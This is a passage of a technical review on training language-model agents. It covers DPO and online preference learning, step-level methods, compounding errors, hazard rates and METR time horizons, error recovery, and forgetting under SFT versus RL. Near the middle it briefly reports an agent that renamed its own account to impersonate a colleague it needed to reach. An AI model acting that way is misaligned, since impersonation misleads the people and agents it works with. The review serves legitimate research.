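The last two policies keep the first two outputs in the same ratio, 7 to 3, so they have the same DPO loss. With β = 0.1, the bad policy's implied rewards for those outputs are each only 0.1 too low, yet it produces the third output 63% of the time. RLHF samples from the current policy during training, so the third output would appear in the samples as soon as the model began to produce it. The KL penalty would then be infinite, and no bounded reward could offset it.

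A real language model gives some probability to almost every text, so the penalty would be large instead of infinite. Local coverage doesn't guarantee a good result either, because C_loc can grow exponentially with the KL limit.

If the missing penalty is the main problem with DPO, adding it should improve results. Song and colleagues added it in HyPO, which trains on fixed pairs but also samples new, unlabelled outputs to measure the reverse KL. On summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate as judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. HyPO still scored below full RLHF, so the missing penalty explains only part of the difference.

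### What fresh comparisons add

Like expert corrections, fixed comparisons go out of date as the model changes. Once an agent has learned to open the right file, its most common mistake may be editing the wrong function. Old pairs may not include this mistake, but new pairs sampled from the agent would.

Tajwar and colleagues found that fresh samples helped most when the best answers were unlikely under the reference model. In one task, the shortest answers earned the most reward, but the reference model rarely produced them. Models trained on more recent samples learned faster and reached higher rewards. The advantage was larger when the researchers also skewed the preference data away from the reference model's usual answers. DPO on fresh pairs did better than DPO on fixed pairs and ordinary RL in these tasks. Fresher samples also improved two other online methods when the reward model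 was trained on realistic preferences.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reports that on-policy DPO improves steadily, but that some existing methods get worse with more training rounds.

### Why fresh samples help without new information

In most of these experiments, a reward model rather than people scored the new outputs, and it had been trained on the same fixed comparisons that DPO used. Sampling from the policy can't add information about human preferences beyond those comparisons, so the improvement needs another explanation.

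Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved that the two routes should give the same result if the policy and the reward model can represent the same set of reward functions and each training stage finds its exact optimum. They then compared the two routes on summarising Reddit posts, using the same human comparisons, starting model, loss and number of training steps. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per post, scored them with the reward model and paired the best with the worst. Online DPO scored about 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when they used only part of the dataset.

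They tested several possible explanations:

- **More training examples.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely helped.
- **Better control of the distance from the reference model.** Both versions used the same form of control, and the gap remained.
- **More varied data for the reward model.** Online training still improved the offline DPO model when all the comparisons came from a single model.
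- **Better generalisation by the reward model.** The reward model did rank unfamiliar summaries better than DPO's implied reward did. But it also did better on familiar ones, which left the original difference unexplained.

The remaining explanation is that judging an output can be simpler than producing one. In a maze, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to know which way to turn in every square. A reward model may therefore learn a simple rule from limited data, and online training then searches only for policies that do well under that rule, whereas DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly.

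If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this by asking for two-word summaries, and online training added only about 1 point. They also tried a reward that counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with a particular human summary. A judge would need to know that human summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. Online training added nothing, although more offline training still raised the score slightly. Both results fit the explanation, but each test also changed the source of the comparisons, so the tests don't fully isolate the effect of how hard judging is relative to producing.

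Checking a patch is usually easier than writing it, so Swamy and colleagues expect a larger gap between fixed and fresh comparisons for agents, but they did not test this. They also doubt that the usual argument for training on a learner's mistakes applies to summaries, because a model that writes one token at a time can't take a token back. An agent can often reverse a bad edit, so it may benefit from fresh data for both reasons.

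### Comparisons over several turns

In a conversation, unlike in summarisation, the final reply follows the model's earlier replies and the user's reactions to them. If another model wrote those earlier replies, a comparison between two final replies trains the current model on a conversation it might never have had. The user might also have responded differently to the current model's replies.

*Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) introduced REFUEL, which uses regression updates, to address this problem in dialogue. The current model generates the conversation leading up to the replies being trained, so the histories change as the model does. In the experiments, methods extended from single-turn RLHF got worse as a conversation went on, while models trained with REFUEL learned to take the whole dialogue into account.

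Agents pose an additional problem for the DPO formula. In a single-turn comparison, log Z cancels because both outputs follow the same prompt. Two agent runs soon reach different states, each with its own Z, so these terms no longer cancel. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) introduced DMPO to remove them, in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*. DMPO penalises changes in how often a policy reaches a state and takes a given action there (the state-action occupancy). This distribution covers all the states at once, so it has a single constant Z. Runs of different lengths would still contain this constant a different number of times, so DMPO also normalises by length.

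The environment's response probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel too. What remains is the DPO loss with a weight on each turn t of a T-turn run, counting from t = 0:

φ(t, T) = γᵗ · (1 − γ^(T−t)) / (1 − γ^T)

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and ten turns, the first turn has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.37 and the last 0.06. Early actions count more because they affect the probability of every later state. As γ approaches 0, the weight of every turn after the first also approaches 0.

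Shi and colleagues report that DMPO beat earlier methods in WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld. They acknowledge that the loss is only an approximation, because an agent's state contains its whole history and some ideal occupancies may be impossible to reach. The new weights also don't change the training states, so if the pairs are fixed, DMPO still trains only on the histories recorded in them.

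### From whole runs to single steps

Preference pairs for agents often match an expert's successful run, as the preferred answer, with one of the student's failed runs. ETO (2024) trains on such pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, and *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) still lists it among the main preference methods for agents. The failed runs show the student's own mistakes, but the loss lowers the probability of every action in them, including the sensible ones. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026), which applies DPO to whole runs of a tool-using planner, describes this feedback as coarse. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that work on reasoning has moved towards comparing individual steps. One such method creates the rejected answers by introducing errors at chosen steps.

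Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, looked for the steps that decided whether an agent succeeded. Their student was an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and handles files, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet served as both expert and judge. The method, CSO, works as follows:

1. The student attempts the training tasks, and the researchers keep its failed runs.
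2. At each step of a failed run, the expert proposes five other actions.
3. The judge picks out steps where the student's action looks poor and at least one alternative looks good.
4. The student continues from each promising alternative until the task ends.
5. If it now succeeds, the alternative becomes the preferred action and the student's original action the rejected one.

Both actions follow the same history, so log Z cancels as in ordinary DPO. The histories come from the student's own runs, as in DAgger. The student also has to finish the run itself, whereas in AggreVaTe the expert finishes it. This rules out routes that only the expert can complete.

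| Training | GAIA, 103 text questions | XBench-DeepSearch, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.9% | 23 |
| More SFT on the student's own successes | 34.9% | 20 |
| ETO, comparing whole runs | 38.9% | 22 |
| DPO on every step, using the judge's scores | 38.9% | 25 |
| IPR, comparing steps from successful and failed runs | 44.6% | 24 |
| CSO | 49.5% | 29 |

CSO leads IPR by about five tasks on each benchmark, so the size of the lead is uncertain even though the scores are based on three runs. The second row matches Lauffer and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on a student's own successful runs helps little.

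The source of the two actions also mattered. On GAIA, pairing the expert's successful actions with the student's failed ones gave 49.5%, compared with 46.6% when both came from the expert and 42.7% when both came from the student. The student's failed actions were useful, but its successful ones were less useful than the expert's. Pairs drawn entirely from the current model gave the weakest result, even though all three versions started from the same failed runs and steps.

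Checking the outcome mattered more than collecting many pairs. Without this check, the method produced 4,126 pairs and scored 43.6%. With both the check and the judge, it produced 671 pairs and scored 49.5%. With the check but no judge, it produced 1,967 pairs and scored 48.5%, so the judge mainly reduced the number of pairs.

Li and colleagues also repeated the process with new failures from each updated student. On GAIA's easiest questions, ETO improved at first but had fallen below the original SFT model by the third round. CSO reached 61.5% in the second round and stayed there in the third. Using fresh failures didn't prevent ETO's decline, probably because each round again penalised the good actions in failed runs.

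Excluding the student's initial attempts, CSO used about 168 million tokens per round to build its pairs, compared with 212 million for ETO and 141 million for DPO on every step. CSO also needs a strong expert, tasks with checkable answers, and software that can restart a run from any step.

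## Do errors compound in today's agents?

The main argument for training on an agent's own states is that one mistake makes the next more likely. The quadratic bound gives only the worst case, so it can't be used to predict how current models behave. Long tasks can also fail simply because more steps bring more chances to go wrong, even if no mistake affects any other. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to measure how the error rate changes after a mistake and how often agents recover.

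### Success with and without recovery

In LeCun's argument, an agent that gets each step right with probability p and can't repair a mistake completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Its success rate falls below s after about ln s / ln p steps. With p = 0.99, it falls below one half at 69 steps, and with p = 0.999, at 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that small gains on short benchmarks can therefore hide large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

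Now suppose the agent can recover. While it is on course, it errs with probability q at each step, and while it is off course, it gets back with probability r. In the long run it must leave the course as often as it returns. If x is the share of steps it spends off course, then (1 − x) · q = x · r, which gives

x = q / (q + r)

The table uses q = 0.01.

| Chance of recovery at each step | Long-run share of steps off course | On course after 100 steps | On course after 500 steps |
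|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 33% | 68% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 95% | 95% |

If the agent only has to be on course at the end, even a 2% chance of recovery keeps its success rate at about two thirds, however long the task is.

These formulas keep q and r fixed. Errors compound in the sense that matters for training if earlier mistakes in a run raise q or lower r. Clustering has the opposite effect on success, because at the same average error rate, more runs are error-free when the errors are concentrated in a few of them. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, 37% of 100-step runs contain no errors. If one run in five has a 5% error rate and the others have no errors, the average rate is still 1%, but 80% of runs contain no errors.

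### Mistakes in the history

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model errs more often after its own errors. In their task, the model sees a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −40, the correct replies to those two words are 12 and −28. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers marked a turn correct if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even if that previous total was wrong.

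Five of the seven models in the first experiment, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Per-turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on, which a constant error rate can't explain.

Accuracy could have fallen because the history grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length alone lowered it somewhat. With length held fixed, accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

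Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories with errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no mistakes, but they got worse as the researchers added mistakes to it.

Thinking models, which reason at length before each reply, were largely unaffected. The accuracy of Qwen3 models in thinking mode stayed about the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have taught these models to aim for a correct answer instead of continuing the pattern in the text. The experiment also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have worked out each turn afresh. In the reasoning that the researchers read, the models did not refer to their earlier answers. Models without thinking also stayed accurate for longer when they saw only the last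 few turns, so working afresh may account for much of the benefit of thinking.

Asking models to check their earlier totals helped less. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step improved at first, but then the checks filled their context window and accuracy dropped sharply. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers without it. With reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120.

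Agents usually work in an environment that reports errors, but the running-sum task doesn't include one. Sinha and colleagues therefore also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that roughly 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is weaker, since an agent may repeat a mistake simply because the step is too hard for it.

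The injected histories show that mistakes can lead to more mistakes, but not that imitation training is the cause. Pretraining could also explain the effect, because it teaches a language model to continue a text in the way it began, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with more of them. Sinha and colleagues did not test this by training copies of a model on different histories.

### Success against the number of steps

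Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine models on four artificial tasks of different lengths. In the task most like agent work, the model had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool that revealed one link at a time. The table gives success rates for five of the models, none of them recent.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
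| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

A geometric decline (pⁿ) fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Some of the declines in the table are steeper than geometric. If Qwen2.5-72B's 87% at eight links came from a constant error rate, it would have completed about 76% of the 16-link chains, but it completed 13%. All the rates are close to multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only about 15 runs. Mittal's projections for well-known benchmarks are unreliable too. A reliability of 0.61 per step implies 2% success over eight steps, but Mittal gives 42%.

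In long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Earlier mistakes may cause part of this drop. In one task, the model keeps account balances, and a wrong balance can make every later balance wrong.

Mittal concludes that the number of steps matters more than the length of the context, because performance declined faster when the model saw a shortened history. In the running-sum task, a shorter history helped. The difference may be that a running total contains everything needed for the next step, while Mittal's shortened histories left out some of the agent's own earlier work. Mittal's comparison therefore changed the available information as well as the length. Giving the model all the operations in one message produced about the same rate of decline as spreading them over many turns, so the decline doesn't depend on a long conversation.

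*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, suggests that poor recovery might make the chance of an error-free run fall faster than a constant error rate predicts. But recovery comes after an error, so it can't change the chance that a run has none. That chance can fall faster only if the error rate rises before the first mistake.

### A half-life for agents

The hazard is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. Much of the debate about how the hazard changes uses data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it estimates how long human experts need for each of its tasks, which are mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the success rate on the curve is 50%.

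Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, modelled agents as having a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human, and found that this fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time (its half-life). METR's estimates of these lengths for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

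Gus Hamilton then fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data, in which the success rate for a task of length t is

S(t) = exp( −(t/s)ᵏ )

Here s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Estimates of k were roughly 0.6 to 0.9 for leading agents and 0.37 for people. Because of these estimates, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026. Ord concludes in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". The next table shows what each value of k implies.

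| Task length relative to the 50% horizon | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The data don't settle which curve to use at the extremes. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but it gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. If the hazard really fell during a task, agents would become more reliable as they went on, which is the opposite of compounding errors.

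### Two kinds of task

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a time-horizon curve can't support this conclusion. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent fails at 1% of steps on the easy tasks and 10% of steps on the hard ones, and neither rate changes during a task.

| Steps | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent hazard at the next step |
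|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 63% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | 47% | 2.2% |
| 40 | 67% | 1% | 34% | 1.2% |

The apparent hazard falls from 5.5% to 1.2% only because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy tasks among them. Someone who saw only the average would fit a k below 1 and conclude that the agent became less likely to fail as it worked. Ord mentioned this problem in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves that some mixtures of tasks can produce the same falling curve even if the hazard rises within every task. The fitted k is therefore only a lower limit on the value within a task.

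METR's tasks differ a great deal in this way. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance of success on each of these tasks, it would have had the same result in all six of METR's usual runs on only about 3% of them.

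Repeated runs can help remove this effect. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task that is equally hard per minute. Using this comparison, Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard in METR's data. In the main analysis, the hazard appeared to rise for nine of the ten leading models in the newer dataset. When the analysis included only tasks that people had been timed on, there was no evidence of a rising hazard for any of the ten.

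The analysis also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. METR's data can't confirm this, because each task has only one length. Human time may also be a poor measure of task length for agents. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, and that difficulty rises steadily with human time outside that range.

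### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao tested the assumption by giving models 24-step tasks and 48-step versions that began with the same 24 steps. Each task was a chain of calculations, xₖ = aₖ · xₖ₋₁ + bₖ, with every result between 0 and 9. The model received the first value and lists of the a's and b's, and had to give every result.

Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 results right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. Further tests of the same model gave gaps of 9.5 to 14 points. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the gap was 31.5 points on the first 48 steps of a 96-step task.

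Zhao then gave the models the long lists but asked for only the first half of the results. Most of Qwen3-8B's gap came from the longer lists, although they added only 144 tokens to the prompt. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the gap, and asking for more results also seemed to hurt.

The hazard also rose within the longer runs. If the second half of each chain had been no harder than the first, the completion rate would have been at least the square of the share of runs that reached the halfway point. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B's completion rate was about 50 percentage points below that level, and gpt-oss-20b's was 13 points below.

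Self-conditioning on wrong answers can't explain this rise, because the hazard counts only each run's first wrong result. But the models may have made and corrected slips in their reasoning. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct halfway value and set the second half as a new task, its failure rate fell back to about that of a short task. This restart removed both the long lists and the model's earlier reasoning, so either could have caused the rise.

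If agent tasks behave in the same way, horizon data will overstate how steeply the hazard rises within a task. The evidence for this effect comes from two open models and one arithmetic task, without tools or error messages.

### Horizons of a working week

METR's time-horizon estimates have meanwhile become very long. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

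If the hazard were constant, an increase in the horizon from 59 minutes to 40 hours would mean that the chance of failure per minute of human work had fallen from 1.2% to 0.03%. Agents could have achieved this by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them, and we can't tell which from the horizon alone. Any remaining compounding hasn't stopped agents from taking on much longer tasks. Agents may also need fewer steps than the human times suggest, since METR notes that they often write code in one go that a person would develop in stages.

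The longest horizon estimates are uncertain. In May 2026 METR warned that its existing tasks could not give reliable horizons above 16 hours. That task set, introduced in January (METR, 2026), contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. The November update added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would change the doubling time by less than 10%.

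### How often agents recover

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether agents recover from errors. They collected 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. They counted an agent as having recovered if the record later showed that the problem was gone, without outside help. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

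| Model | Runs | Errors | Share of errors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 66% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 61% |
| GPT-5, on a different set of web tasks | 273 | 201 | 33% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made about half as many errors per run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and recovered from more of them. The difference in recovery remained on tasks where the models in the first three rows all made errors. GPT-5 worked on different tasks with different software, so its lower rate may not be due to the model itself.

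Recovery was usually quick when it happened, with a median of two steps in the desktop set and three in the web set. But 45% of the errors in the desktop set were never repaired, which fits poorly with a fixed chance of recovery at each step. Suppose instead that an agent errs on 1% of steps, and that 45% of its errors are permanent and make the task fail. Its success rate still declines geometrically with the number of steps, but more slowly than if every error were permanent. It falls below one half at about 150 steps instead of 69, or at about 200 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate.

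Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Recovery probably helps, but easier tasks would also lead to both more recovery and more success. Runs with partial recovery contain at least two errors, so they may involve especially hard tasks. Agents completed some tasks without recovering from any of their errors, so an unrepaired error doesn't always cause failure.

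After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of those of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. If so, a mistake followed by its repair could make the history more useful to the agent, whereas the uncorrected mistakes in the running-sum task made the history worse. Another possible explanation for the gap is that some types of error are easy both to make and to fix.

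In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs, mostly of teams of agents answering research questions. Claude read each run and identified the earliest fault that led to the failure. Half of these faults occurred within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the history contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

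A single error can persist without causing a growing series of new ones. One agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply because it falsely believed it had asked the right person.

The 95 runs can't show how often agents recover from errors, because a run in which an agent noticed and fixed its error would probably have succeeded and so would not be in the sample. Looking for the earliest fault also biases the results toward early steps. Some failures had another cause. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the main agent, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written.

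### Separating the possible causes

*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that five papers often cited as evidence that performance declines with length actually varied something else, such as the number of facts to combine or the time a human would need. The same problem affects most of the evidence on agents. Longer tasks tend to be harder and to produce longer histories, and one misunderstanding can cause several errors.

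The injected histories separate the effect of mistakes from the effect of length, and Zhao's paired chains lengthen the task while keeping the steps the same. Repeated runs show how concentrated failures are in particular tasks, but not whether the errors within a run share a cause. The recovery studies only observe agents as they work, so they can't separate the effect of a mistake from the difficulty of the task.

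None of these studies tests whether a mismatch between training and deployment states causes the errors. Testing this requires copies of a model that differ only in their training histories, each run both from the start of a task and after a mistake. Gao and colleagues' comparison of teacher and student histories, which included restarts after a mistake, comes closest.

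## Does the source of the states matter more than the kind of feedback?

Models trained by RL often keep more of their earlier abilities than models trained by SFT. Many researchers credit on-policy data, but the two methods also differ in their feedback and often in how far they move the model from its starting point. That distance depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and how unlikely the training text was under the starting model. A plain comparison of RL with SFT changes the states, the feedback and the distance together, so it can't show which one matters.

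Most experiments on this question measure forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before training. They mainly have the model give a single answer without tools, so the state is just the question and the text written so far.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could cross two sources of states with two kinds of feedback:

| | Teacher's actions or token scores | Reward for the outcome |
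|---|---|---|
| Teacher's states | SFT or offline distillation | Student tries one action partway through a teacher's run |
| Student's states | DAgger or on-policy distillation | RL |

The top-right combination is unusual. In a coding task, the student could choose one command at turn 10 of a teacher's run, and the teacher would then finish the task. The reward would apply only to the student's command, so every training state would come from the teacher's run. For a fair comparison, the teacher would also have to finish the runs in the bottom-right cell, whereas in ordinary RL the student finishes its own runs.

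Each combination would need the same total compute, including the compute used to generate text, and its own learning-rate search. The researchers would then test all four students from the start of a task, after a mistake and on unrelated abilities. The two factors might also interact. If training on states the student reaches helps only when the teacher gives good feedback in those states, neither factor matters more in general.

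The main experiments so far compare two of these combinations or vary something close to one of the factors.

### Forgetting and distance from the base model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool calls, using the same prompts for SFT and RL. The RL method was GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no penalty for moving away from the base model. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on six general benchmarks. As performance on the new task improved, the benchmark scores hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter robot policy showed the same pattern.

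The best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL divergence, KL(base ‖ trained), between the base model and the trained model, averaged over prompts from the new task. A single curve based only on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, across training methods.

To study the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues used a much smaller network that recognised handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different policies could be perfect. SFT trained the network to copy one arbitrary choice of correct labels, while RL rewarded any correct answer. KL explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much its weights had changed.

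Suppose the base model sees a 4 and gives a probability of 0.5 to "4", 0.2 to "8" and 0.3 to odd digits. These policies are all perfect:

| Policy | "4" | "8" | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original ratio | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Always answer "4" | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always answer "8" | 0 | 1 | 1.61 |

Sampling from the base model and discarding wrong answers gives the first policy, which is the closest. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a 0-or-1 reward also converges to the closest perfect policy. (The table and the proof use reverse KL, whereas the best predictor of forgetting was forward KL.)

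SFT on labels calculated to keep the network as close as possible to its base version caused less forgetting than RL did. On-policy training is therefore one way to find a nearby solution, but well-chosen labels can do even better. This experiment can't test whether the source of the states matters, because each state is a single image and both methods used the same images, with only the labels differing.

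A further test on the chemistry questions crossed the source of the training answers (the current model or elsewhere) with whether the method lowered the probability of wrong answers. Training on the model's own answers caused less forgetting whether or not the method lowered that probability. But training on these answers changes the target tokens as well as the states, because the model already assigned fairly high probability to the tokens in its own answers.

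### Tests of other explanations

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, October 2025) compared the methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The answers used for SFT came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the change in points on the trained task, followed by the average change on the other tasks.

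| Model and task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | +24.2 / −5.6 | +5.7 / −2.9 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +6.4 / +0.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +11.9 / +0.1 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

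REINFORCE, an older RL method that doesn't compare attempts within a group, caused little forgetting in most cases, so GRPO's way of calculating advantages can't be the main reason for RL's good retention. In some cases the models trained with REINFORCE may have forgotten little because they learned little, but on Countdown the Qwen model gained slightly more with REINFORCE than with SFT. Chen and colleagues also removed GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model, which made little difference except for the Llama models trained on IFEval.

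One proposed explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. In a simulation, one bell curve represented old knowledge and another represented the new task. Minimising reverse KL, as RL does, moved the new curve to its target and left the old one largely intact. Minimising forward KL, as SFT does, also took probability from the old curve. When the model had only one curve to move, forward KL preserved slightly more old knowledge. Reverse KL also caused forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

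Another experiment kept the SFT loss and changed only when the model generated its training answers. A model trained on its own correct answers, all sampled before training, forgot a lot. When the researchers sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the model forgot little or nothing and scored at least as well on the trained task as a model given ordinary SFT. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model trained to give shorter answers. Fresh samples shortened the answers without lowering accuracy, while a fixed dataset shortened them less and lowered accuracy.

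Distance from the base model alone does not easily explain why training on the model's own old answers causes forgetting. In the digit example, the base model's correct samples define the perfect policy closest to the base model, so a model that learned them exactly should hardly have moved. The forgetting may come from repeated large updates on a finite sample. Thinking Machines suggested a similar explanation for why Qwen3-32B got worse after training on its own text.

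### How much depends on the learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons. They kept the SFT data and loss but lowered the learning rate and the batch size. Smaller batches mean more updates in each pass over the data, so the model can still learn the task in small steps. The table again gives the change on the trained task, then the change on the other tasks.

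| Model and task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Most of the forgetting disappeared even though the states still came from another model. RL still led to better retention for the smaller model. Chen and colleagues had also tried training on the model's own answers with a lower learning rate, but the model didn't reach the same score on the trained task even with more passes.

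This criticism applies less directly to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs across many settings. But Joshi and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter model, also found settings that produced large gains with little forgetting on the chemistry and tool-call tasks. The model's size or the range of settings may explain the disagreement.

At the highest learning rates, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests with free-form answers and by 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. Some of the apparent forgetting may therefore reflect trouble producing a usable answer rather than lost knowledge.

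### The same teacher on different states

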